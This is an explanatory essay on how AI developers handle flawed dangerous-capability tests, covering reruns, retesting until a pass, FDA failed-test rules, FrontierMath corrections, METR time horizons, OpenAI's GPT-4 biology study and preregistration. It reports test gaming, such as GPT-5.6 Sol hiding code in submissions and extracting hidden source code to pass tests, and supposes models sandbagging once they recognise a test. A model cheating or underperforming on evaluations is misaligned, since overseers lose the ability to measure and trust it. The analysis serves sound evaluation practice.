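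The same approach works for whole tests. Suppose a developer has 20 results, two alarming and 18 reassuring. It could audit both alarming results in full and have a program pick five of the reassuring ones at random for the same audit. If a fault had spoiled six of the 18, the five would include at least one of those six about 91% of the time, and the developer would then know to check the rest. If the fault had spoiled only one of the 18, the chance of finding it would be 28%, so a clean sample would not show that all the reassuring results were sound.

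## Was the corrected test run again?

Once a developer has found a real fault in a test and applied the fix evenly, it still has to decide what to do about the old result. It can discard the result, argue that it means less than it seems to, re-score the old answers under a corrected key or rule, or run the model again on the corrected test. A developer may say that any of these deals with the flaw, but an outsider learns much more from some than from others.

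### What each response can establish

The analyst in the running example starts with a 0.2 probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose a test raises an alarm but later turns out to be void. The table shows what she should believe after each response, if the corrected test is as accurate as the earlier sound test.

| Response | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|
| Discard the result | 0.20 |
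| Argue it down in prose | Between 0.20 and 0.69, depending on how much of the argument she accepts |
| Re-score the old answers, if they are still usable | 0.69 if the alarm remains, 0.03 if the model now passes |
| Rerun the corrected test | 0.69 after an alarm, 0.03 after a pass |

Discarding the alarm only returns her to 0.2, as with any void test. If 0.2 was high enough to justify a test, it is hard to see why it should now be low enough to release the model without one. The developer can honestly say it has withdrawn the result, as long as it doesn't then count the model as having passed.

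An argument about the test can't take her below 0.2 either, because at most it can show that the test was void. Such an argument can still be useful, because it often implies a prediction. Suppose a developer says its model solved a hacking task only because the testers had left the answer in a file. If that is true, the model should fail once they delete the file. Deleting it and rerunning the test is usually better than reasoning further about what the model would have done.

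Only re-scoring and rerunning can give the developer evidence that the model is safe. They can also produce the alarming result again, which is a reason to give some credit to a developer that chooses them.

### When re-scoring is enough

Re-scoring is enough if the fault couldn't have affected what the model did. On the earlier virology test, the weak model that shared the answer key's ten mistakes never saw the key, so it would have given the same answers if the key had been right. Re-scoring those answers removes the false alarm and takes almost no work.

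Faults in the statistics can also be fixed without testing any model again, which is how METR removed its unjustified penalty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a different statistical method. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for models, although difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Fithian needed only the old results to show this, but recalculation can't determine how a model would have done on a task it never attempted.

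A broken environment is different because it can change the model's behaviour. Suppose the software shuts a container down 20 minutes into a task that needs an hour. The transcript ends there, so nobody can tell from it whether the model would have succeeded.

The earlier hacking test had a less obvious problem of this kind. The fully corrected score of 65 treated eight tasks as failures because the model had read the answers in a leftover file. A model that has found the answer has little reason to work it out, so those runs don't show whether it could have solved the tasks. If the engineers delete the file and rerun the eight tasks, and the model solves five of them, its score is 70.

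If a question left out a condition, the model's answer may be a good answer to a different question, so the developer needs to ask the model the corrected question. The developer can rerun only the faulty questions, provided it includes those the model passed as well as those it failed.

The same distinction applies to tests with people. If the graders of the Opus 4 bioweapon trial had misread their rubric, new graders could have marked the same plans again. If members of the control group had secretly used Claude, the testers would have needed new volunteers, because the original ones had already practised the task.

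### How drug makers handle a failed test

Drug manufacturers have dealt with this problem for decades. Before releasing a batch, a US manufacturer has to test whether the batch meets its specification, such as containing 90 to 110% of the stated amount of the drug. A result outside that range may mean that the batch is bad or that the laboratory made a mistake, and the manufacturer would usually prefer it to be a laboratory mistake.

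In 1992 the US government took Barr Laboratories to court, partly over how the company handled failing test results. The judge found in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (Wolin, 1993) that Barr's past investigations fell far short of what the regulations required. Barr had rejected failing results because later retests passed. By the time of the trial, it had a new rule for failures the laboratory couldn't explain. Two more analysts retested the same sample, and Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the specification.

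The judge rejected that rule too. Under it, a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass with an average of just over 90, although the results are so close together that the true value could easily be 89. Barr said other companies used the same procedure, but the judge didn't accept this as a defence.

But he called the government's position extreme. It had argued that a single failing result condemns a batch unless the company can invalidate it. Laboratories can't always trace a mistake, so in his view enough passing retests could outweigh an unexplained failure if the product's history and other results supported them. The number needed was a matter of scientific judgement, but the company had to decide beforehand when to stop testing.

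According to The Pink Sheet's *QC LAB DATA MUST BE KEPT AND INVESTIGATIONS DOCUMENTED*, a trade-press report, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent its district offices a summary of the ruling and added parts of the ruling to its guide for laboratory inspections. In 2006 the FDA issued guidance specifically on failing results, and in 2022 it updated the terminology and clarified the guidance on outliers and averages. The current version, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), is not legally binding, though some of its steps rest on binding regulations. It recommends roughly the following procedure.

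1. **Look for a cause in the laboratory.** The analyst tells a supervisor, who checks the calculations, instruments and raw data without assuming what went wrong. The laboratory keeps the original preparations so that it can test its ideas. If it suspects that an instrument briefly malfunctioned, for example, it can put the same solution through again.
2. **Invalidate the result only if there is a cause.** The laboratory needs to have documented an event that could reasonably have produced the failure. A passing retest doesn't count as such an event.
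3. **Widen the search if the laboratory finds nothing.** The company reviews how it made the batch. If the failure is genuine, it also has to examine other batches that may have the same problem.
4. **Retest under a plan.** The company sets the maximum number of retests in advance and doesn't change it in response to the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory at the end, it rejects the batch or holds it for further investigation.
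5. **Bring in a second analyst.** Someone at least as experienced as the first analyst should often do some of the retests, although the FDA doesn't insist on this in every case.
6. **Report each result separately.** Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, and so do results of 80, 85 and 105. The first set tends to confirm the failure, while the second suggests that the measurements are unreliable. Someone who saw only the average would miss both problems.
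7. **Decide on the batch.** If the laboratory clearly made an error, the retest replaces the original result, which stays on file. If nobody found a cause, the failing result counts in the decision along with all the others.

A company can still release a batch after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5 and seven retests fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The investigation finds no laboratory error, and everything else known about the batch looks normal. The company might reasonably conclude that the first result was wrong, but only after a full investigation.

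FDA inspectors found companies that retested until they got a passing result and then ignored the failing one without a scientific reason. The agency calls this "testing into compliance" and regards it as unscientific and contrary to good manufacturing practice.

One of the FDA's smaller rules would be especially useful for AI tests. Analysts who know they have made an obvious error, such as spilling a solution, should record it immediately and not finish the analysis just to see the result. Similarly, a developer that notices a broken software container halfway through a test should stop and log the fault. If it lets the test finish, it can accept a passing result but use the fault to dismiss a worrying one.

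A failing result triggers the procedure but a passing one usually doesn't, so on its own the procedure would be a one-sided audit. Laboratories partly make up for this by measuring reference samples at intervals. If those readings are off, the laboratory sets aside all the data from the suspect period, including passes. AI testers can do something similar by regularly running a program that is given the correct solutions, as Zhu and colleagues recommend for checking graders.

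The comparison also has an important limit. A tablet contains a fixed amount of drug, so seven readings near 99 are good evidence that a reading of 89.5 was a mistake. A dangerous capability test measures what a model can do. If the model genuinely breaks into a simulated network once in eight attempts, the seven failures don't make the success a mistake.

### Retesting until the model passes

A model can give different answers each time it takes a test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run and eight different problems in total, so it solved only four of them both times. The runs used different software, which may account for some of the difference.

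Suppose a model exceeds the alarm threshold in 80% of runs. The probability that it exceeds the threshold in all of five independent runs is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. So a developer that wants a pass has about a 67% chance of getting at least one run below the threshold in five attempts. The table gives the chance of at least one pass for other models and numbers of runs.

| Number of runs | Model exceeds the threshold in 95% of runs | In 80% of runs | In 50% of runs |
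|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% | 88% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | Over 99% |

How much a pass should reassure the analyst depends on how many times the developer was prepared to rerun the test. Suppose the original test was sound and its alarm raised her probability that the model is dangerous from 0.20 to 0.69. If the developer had committed to exactly one rerun and the model passes it, the two results cancel and her probability returns to 0.20. If the developer would have rerun the test up to five times, stopping at the first pass, and tells her only that the model passed on a rerun, her probability falls only to 0.48. This is because a dangerous model would pass at least once in five runs 41% of the time, while a safe one almost always would. The 0.20 and 0.48 figures both assume that errors in different runs are unrelated.

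A developer can avoid this problem by committing to five runs, publishing all of them and going with the majority. The model that exceeds the threshold in 80% of runs would then pass only about 6% of the time. A stricter developer might fail a model if any of the five runs exceeds the threshold, but a model that does so in just 10% of runs would then fail 41% of the time. Which rule is better depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

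Attackers can also retry. A model that completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts has the same 67% chance of completing it at least once in five attempts. If an attacker can keep trying, the average score may understate the danger, and a developer has even less reason to discount a success because of a few failed attempts.

### FrontierMath's corrected problems

Evaluators corrected FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark used to test GPT-5 Pro, and then published new scores. The case is large and unusually well documented, though the benchmark does not test a dangerous capability.

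Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, originally had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time and found that about 1 in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of these reports were right, but said it would have people check them thoroughly before releasing new scores.

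Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. The changelog on its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page shows that it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350 in total. The earlier reviewers rightly used a random sample, but a sample reveals only the kinds of error its reviewers can spot, and they evidently missed most of the errors in theirs.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The rise makes sense because any model that finds the right answer loses a point when the answer key is wrong, and a model can gain a point from the error only by giving the same wrong answer. Such a match is very hard to get by guessing, since FrontierMath's answers are often large numbers or complicated mathematical objects.

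It is harder to say how much of the increase came from the corrections. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post from a firm that sells AI consulting, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35.4% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, and 72.5% on the new one. The post attributes most of the difference to the corrections, but it also warns that the two figures come from different reporting dates.

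The changelog makes it possible to check this claim. Epoch scores models on the Tier 4 problems it keeps private, which numbered 48 before the corrections and 41 after. A score of 35.4% is 17 out of 48. Suppose Epoch had only regraded the old answers. In the best case for GPT-5.5, it would have failed all seven removed problems and gained credit for all twelve corrected ones, giving it 29 out of 41, or 71%. That is still slightly below 72.5%, and the best case is unlikely, so new attempts or different settings probably account for part of the increase.

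Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays Epoch's statement that it had "backfilled" scores for some notable models, including recent Claude Opus models, which could mean regrading old answers or running the models again. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch used the same standard software and maximum reasoning effort for every model in its comparison, so the new scores should at least be comparable with one another. To separate the effects of the corrections and a new run, Epoch could publish two scores for the same model on the corrected problems, one from its old answers and one from new ones.

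If Tier 4 had been a dangerous capability test with an alarm threshold of 50%, GPT-5.5's old score would have been below the threshold and its new score above it. Epoch published the higher scores, but that isn't evidence that a developer would do the same in that situation, because AI companies like high scores in mathematics, and one of them, OpenAI, funded the benchmark.

### METR's longer tasks

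METR had a different problem with its time horizons, because models had become too good for the test. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of the tasks. With so few failures left, a model's estimated horizon can depend heavily on how METR scores a few runs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol had two very different horizons, depending on how METR counted cheating.

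Regrading can't fix a test that is too easy, so METR needed harder tasks. In November 2026 it published results from a new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, says the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

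These results extend the measurements to harder work but don't by themselves correct the old ones. To find out which of GPT-5.6 Sol's two figures was closer to the truth, METR would have to give that model the longer tasks. Even a good measurement of Opus 5.5 wouldn't narrow the range for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newsroom America doesn't report that METR remeasured any model whose earlier horizon was unreliable.

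### The limits of a rerun

Reruns can take a lot of computing and time. FrontierMath allows a model up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on each problem, so one complete run of its 326 private problems could use 326 million. METR says that because of its limited capacity it may measure new models late or skip them entirely, so retesting an old model leaves less time for new ones. Human trials take even longer. A developer that can't do a full rerun can repeat a random sample of tasks and report the wider margin of error.

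The model may also have changed. If a developer gives its model more safety training after an alarm and then reruns the test, a lower score could be due to the correction or to the training. The developer should therefore keep an exact copy of the original model and test that copy with the same software and the same limits on time and computing power, or change one thing at a time. Outside evaluators often can't do this, because companies withdraw old models. Even when they can, small changes in the results may mean little. Most of the time horizons that METR (2026) re-estimated in January were within the old margins of error.

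Finally, questions and solutions can end up in a model's training data, and a rerun would then overstate what the model can do. Epoch guards against this by withholding some problems and solutions from OpenAI, which has access to the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two groups. On the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see in full and 42% of those Epoch had held back. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see in full and 55% of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant, though with only 20 problems held back on Tier 4, Epoch could easily miss a modest advantage from prior access.

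A model that recognises a test might also score lower, if it has learned what its testers are looking for and performs below its ability. A low score on the rerun would then look like a successful correction. To check, the developer can write new tasks of the same kind and see whether the model does equally well on them. The new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the developer should also give both sets to an earlier model that has seen neither.

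## Were the rules set, and the correction made, before the deployment decision?

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 May and gets an alarming score on 3 May. On 10 May it decides to release the model anyway. On 20 May it publishes a report explaining that the score came from runs that shouldn't have counted.

The dates show two problems. The developer chose which runs to count after it knew the score, and it explained the alarm after it had decided on the release. Either problem can occur without the other. If the developer had written its rule for excluding runs in April but applied it only on 20 May, the score couldn't have influenced the rule, but the decision of 10 May couldn't have been based on the corrected result. If it had instead written the rule on 5 May and recalculated the score the same day, the decision could have been based on the corrected result, but the developer might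 have chosen the rule because it gave a passing score.

### Explanations written after the decision

A developer that has already released a model has a strong reason to explain away an alarm, whether or not the alarm was justified. In the running example, 260 of 1,000 models trigger an alarm, and 180 of those are dangerous.

Suppose a developer that is still undecided examines its test and becomes convinced of a serious flaw in 70% of the 80 false alarms (56 cases) and 20% of the 180 true ones (36 cases). When it announces a flaw, the probability of danger is 36/92, or 0.39. Suppose instead that the developer has already released the model and would publish an explanation after 95% of alarms of either kind. It would then explain 76 false alarms and 171 true ones, so the probability of danger after an explanation is 171/247, or 0.69, the same as after the alarm alone. The analyst therefore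 has no reason to change the estimate after reading the explanation.

The date matters less if the report contains evidence that readers can check, such as the transcripts of the excluded runs. Developers should also publish flaws they discover after a release, especially flaws that made a model look safer than it was.

A correction made two days before a launch may be no better than one made two days after. By then the developer may have briefed journalists and promised the model to customers, so the decision has in effect already been made. Short testing periods make it more likely that corrections come this late. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. A team that gets a worrying result on Tuesday, with a launch on Friday, has time to write an explanation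 but probably not to repair the test and run it again.

So it is more useful to ask whether the developer could still have postponed the launch when it made the correction. Outsiders can get some idea by comparing the dates of the alarming score and the launch announcement, and by checking whether the developer has ever delayed a model because a suspected flaw in the evaluation did not explain the alarm.

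### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended on what counted as a success. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some cases, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

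METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways. The last column compares each figure with a 40-hour threshold invented for illustration.

| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Not at all (METR drops the runs) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks | Above |

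Someone could defend each of these rules in good faith. The horizon is supposed to reflect whether a model can do the task it was given, so a run that avoids the task looks like a failure. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, which is a reason to drop the run. Someone worried about hacking might say that a model that breaks into its own test has shown a dangerous skill and should get credit for it.

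A developer with a 40-hour threshold and a launch date would probably find the first argument the most persuasive. If the developer had set no rule before the test, nobody could tell whether it would have found that argument as persuasive if the figures had come out in the opposite order.

METR did have a rule, since its standard method already counted cheating as failure. It published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement of what the model could do, although it could truthfully have reported 11.3 hours as the result of its usual procedure. The standard rule works well when cheating is rare, because a few runs make little difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five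 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

Even the lowest figure would not settle the matter for this imaginary developer, because that figure's confidence interval reaches 40 hours. The verdict could depend on whether the developer compares its threshold with the estimate or with the top of the interval, so it would need to have chosen between them beforehand. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the developer would need to have settled those in advance too.

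Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots, which would make anyone question the scale.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this mainly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own time-horizon test did little to support it. METR could have drawn much the same conclusion from the trend before anyone ran the test.

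### OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study

An older case shows how the choice of statistical test can have the same effect as the choice of scoring rule. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a study of whether GPT-4 helped people find the information needed to make a biological weapon. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use GPT-4, and the biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

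Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of making a weapon, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the grading rubrics. Its expert graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The differences in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

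By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. This becomes a problem when they make many comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of people give 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability that at least one would look significant by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The Bonferroni adjustment divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 50 would have to meet a threshold of 0.1%.

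OpenAI applied this adjustment. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so made no adjustment.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that this was the wrong test. The Bonferroni adjustment guards against researchers who try dozens of comparisons with no clear hypothesis and then report whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI's obvious question from the start was whether the model made people more accurate, and that question needs one test and no adjustment. He described the result as the reverse of the usual abuse of statistics, because a needless adjustment had made a real effect look insignificant. He thought OpenAI had probably done this by mistake.

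Some of his other arguments are weaker. He counted how many experts scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had used to indicate increased concern, and found that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. He compared this to the 1 in 32 chance of flipping five coins and getting all tails. But the same people did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task, so the five results are not independent as coin flips are.

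He also noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that level on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five of the 50 experts were going to reach that level anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

The adjustment has some merit, because OpenAI made many comparisons and without it could easily have announced that GPT-4 helped with a task when it did not. OpenAI also published the size of each effect and disclosed in a footnote the test that would have come out differently, so Marcus could cite that footnote in his criticism. It interpreted the results more cautiously than a bare "not significant" would suggest, writing that the special version of GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats.

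But the adjustment suits the task-by-task comparisons better than the main question. OpenAI framed its headline finding in terms of accuracy, so total accuracy is the natural thing to test. Walsh (2024), reviewing the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, adds that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants. OpenAI itself said that a study of this size could detect only very large effects, so a non-significant result doesn't justify the words "at most".

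The adjustment also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a single test at the 5% level would detect a worrying uplift 80% of the time. At the 0.1% level, it would detect the same uplift only about 27% of the time. If an analyst starts with a 0.2 probability that a model provides such uplift, a non-significant result should lower that probability to 0.05 at the 5% level, but only to 0.15 at the 0.1% level. OpenAI wrote that common statistical methods aim to avoid false positives, while a false negative may be much worse in tests of dangerous capabilities.

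OpenAI's report does not mention a preregistered plan. If OpenAI had written beforehand that total accuracy among experts was the main outcome, it would have had to report a significant effect. If it had instead planned to treat all 50 comparisons equally, Marcus could have criticised the plan but not suggested that the analysis hid anything. Without a plan, Marcus's choice of test is also open to suspicion, because he made it after seeing that accuracy had gone up. He asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test.

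### Results that would have changed the conclusion

OpenAI intended its biology study to lead to a "tripwire", a test that would give warning when a model became dangerous. But it also said nobody yet knew how much uplift would be dangerous. So even if OpenAI had settled the statistical test beforehand, it would still have had to decide afterwards what the result meant.

Company reports from 2025 had the same gap. When OpenAI released o3, it said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, the model was close to the highest score the test could usefully measure, and on the others it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results meant the model had not yet reached that capability, or what results would have shown that it had.

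Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge of dangerous weapons but did not compare the scores with people's. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. Critics asked the companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, which takes much less work than building a better test.

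Because of this omission, readers can't tell whether the verdict depended on the scores. As the earlier calculation showed, a verdict gives readers no information if the developer would have announced it whatever the scores were.

Scoring rules can also be easy to miss in these reports. Google DeepMind first gave a model one attempt at each task in a test of AI research ability, and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. Either rule may be reasonable, depending on whether people who use the model can easily try again. But if a developer set a threshold of 0.5 without saying how many attempts it would count, it could pick whichever rule gave the result it wanted.

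Anthropic's policy at the time partly answered the criticism. In a footnote to the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company said that where possible it would describe the test results it believed would show that a model needed stronger security. This is harder for some capabilities than for others. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its junior researchers, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". A developer in that position can't name a decisive score, but it could still say beforehand which kinds of work would change its judgement if the model did them unaided.

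### A security standard changed before a release

Developers can also change the consequences of a result. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security requirements of ASL-3, the standard it was about to apply to that model. The standard is meant to stop most attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic's policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people it had to defend against. The new version also excluded sophisticated insiders not working for a state, and all insiders compromised by a state.

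Nobody corrected a measurement here, and Opus 4's test results didn't change. But the timing raises the same suspicion, because a company that finds it can't meet a standard might lower it.

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its website and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It argued that the danger of amateurs making weapons comes from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. The other danger covered by the standard was AI that automates AI research. There, Anthropic worried that a model would sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft either.

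Critics replied that thieves might take a valuable model for other reasons and then spread it widely, and that outsiders didn't know how many employees the new exclusion covered. They also wondered whether the company had met the old standard. The changelog does not address that question, although an answer would have done more to resolve the suspicion than any argument about how models spread.

The timing of Anthropic's revision could be a coincidence, but not a very likely one. A developer that releases a model every two months and revises its policy at random times would make about 13% of its revisions in the eight days before a release. There is also an innocent explanation besides coincidence. Anthropic has said that in the lead-up to the release it decided to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3 without being sure that the model required it. People who are about to apply a standard for the first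 time read it closely and notice requirements that seem pointless, though they also notice requirements they can't meet.

Obsolete reported another change, which bears more directly on whether the rules were set in advance. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, including the tests that would give warning of it. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, saying that its thresholds did not naturally fall into separate levels and that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity. When it later released Opus 4, it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests.

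An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and rejected the suggestion that the company could change its commitments at any time. Under the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version before it takes effect and to record the differences, so outsiders could find both changes and argue about them.

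This procedure makes changes visible, but it doesn't stop the company from changing a rule just before it would apply. Anthropic has also revised the policy more often since then. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, its fifth version since late February. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the February rewrite turned some of the company's own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

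With so many revisions, some will fall just before a release. A developer could remove most of the doubt about its motives by promising to apply any change that loosens a requirement only to models it has not yet started testing. If a requirement is pointless, keeping it for one more model should be a small burden.

### What to write down before a test

Researchers in other fields call this kind of advance commitment preregistration. They publish a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a version for studies of how AI models behave in situations such as economic games and moral dilemmas. These studies don't usually test dangerous capabilities, but they involve many of the same choices as studies that do.

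To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. She varied the model, the instructions and the treatment of extreme answers, among other things, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the opposite effect. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a check on one another.

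The table adapts her template to the earlier hacking test, which has 100 tasks and an alarm threshold of 60. It also includes a prediction of the score and the assumptions behind the test, which Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare and justify.

| What the plan covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and set-up | The exact version of the model, the full instructions, the software, and a limit of four hours per task |
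| Scoring | A task counts as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of three attempts. Reading a leftover answer counts as a failure |
| Exclusions | The team excludes a run only if the container crashes, and replaces it with a new run |
| Threshold | The alarm goes off if the top of the 95% confidence interval reaches 60 |
| Assumptions | The tasks resemble real attacks, and the model is trying its best. If either is false, a low score is not reassuring |
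| Prediction | The team expects a score between 40 and 50. The previous model scored 38 |
| Consequences | After an alarm, the developer adds the stricter safeguards before release |
| Earlier trials | The team has tried four sets of instructions on an unfinished version of the model, with these scores |

After an alarm, a developer may argue that the score is too surprising to believe, a problem raised in the discussion of Bayes' rule. The prediction helps readers check whether the score really surprised the team. If the team predicted 45 and the model scored 66, the surprise is genuine, although readers may still think the prediction was careless. A team that predicted 58 can't argue that 66 is too surprising to believe.

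Preregistration developed in fields where researchers usually hope to find an effect. Vaccaro reports that in one large psychology project, 97% of the original studies had significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. A developer testing for a dangerous capability may instead hope not to find it, so its plan has to specify the choices that can make a model look weak, such as unhelpful instructions, few attempts, strict graders or a statistical test that only a huge effect could pass.

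A developer could run the test privately, find a set of rules that gives a passing score, and then register those rules. Vaccaro would therefore require an account of all earlier trials. A dishonest developer could lie in it, but the lie would be on record and a former employee could expose it. The account is especially important for AI companies, which often test unfinished versions of a model during training and so already have a good idea of how the final version will score.

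Vaccaro thinks preregistration is more worthwhile when AI experiments are cheap, because a researcher who can try a thousand versions for a few dollars is the one most likely to find a version that works. Others object that preregistration isn't worthwhile when anybody can run another experiment in seconds. This objection is even weaker for dangerous capability tests, because outsiders usually can't repeat a test on a model without safeguards.

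Publishing the plan for a bioweapons test could reveal dangerous information or help the tasks leak into training data. The developer can instead deposit the plan with an outside body, or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one word of the plan would change the code, so an auditor who later sees the plan can confirm that it is the original.

Writing a rule early doesn't make it a good rule. A threshold that no score can reach would satisfy every requirement in this section.

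### Flaws that nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to pre-specification is that test designers can't list flaws they haven't thought of. A developer that stuck to its plan after finding such a flaw would have to act on results it knew were wrong.

Anthropic's experience partly supports the objection. Its first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue, from all the evidence, that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

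At the same time, Anthropic listed four ways it had departed from the old policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, which it said gave its teams time to improve them. It had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and one set had not been designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic thought all four posed minimal risk.

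The first two departures may well have made the tests better, but the third could have made a model look less capable than it was. Banning all departures would have prevented the improvements, but allowing any departure would also have permitted the omission. Readers need an account of each departure and its likely effect on the score, and Anthropic provided at least a brief one.

A developer can decide in advance how it will deal with flaws, even if it can't predict them all. The FDA's guidance on failed drug tests takes this approach, since it doesn't list every mistake a laboratory might make. Vaccaro's template also allows staged decisions. For example, a researcher might write that she will switch to harder questions from a reserve set if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. Vaccaro accepts other departures from a plan as long as researchers disclose and justify them.

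For a dangerous capability test, the procedure might read as follows.

1. Anyone who suspects a flaw records it, with the date and whether they have seen the score.
2. Reviewers who don't know the score decide which runs the flaw affected, among passes and failures alike.
3. The team repairs the test and runs it again if the flaw could have changed what the model did, with a number of runs it fixed beforehand.
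4. The developer publishes the result under the original rules next to the corrected one.
5. If reasonable ways of handling the flaw give different verdicts, the developer treats the test as inconclusive and does not count it as a pass.
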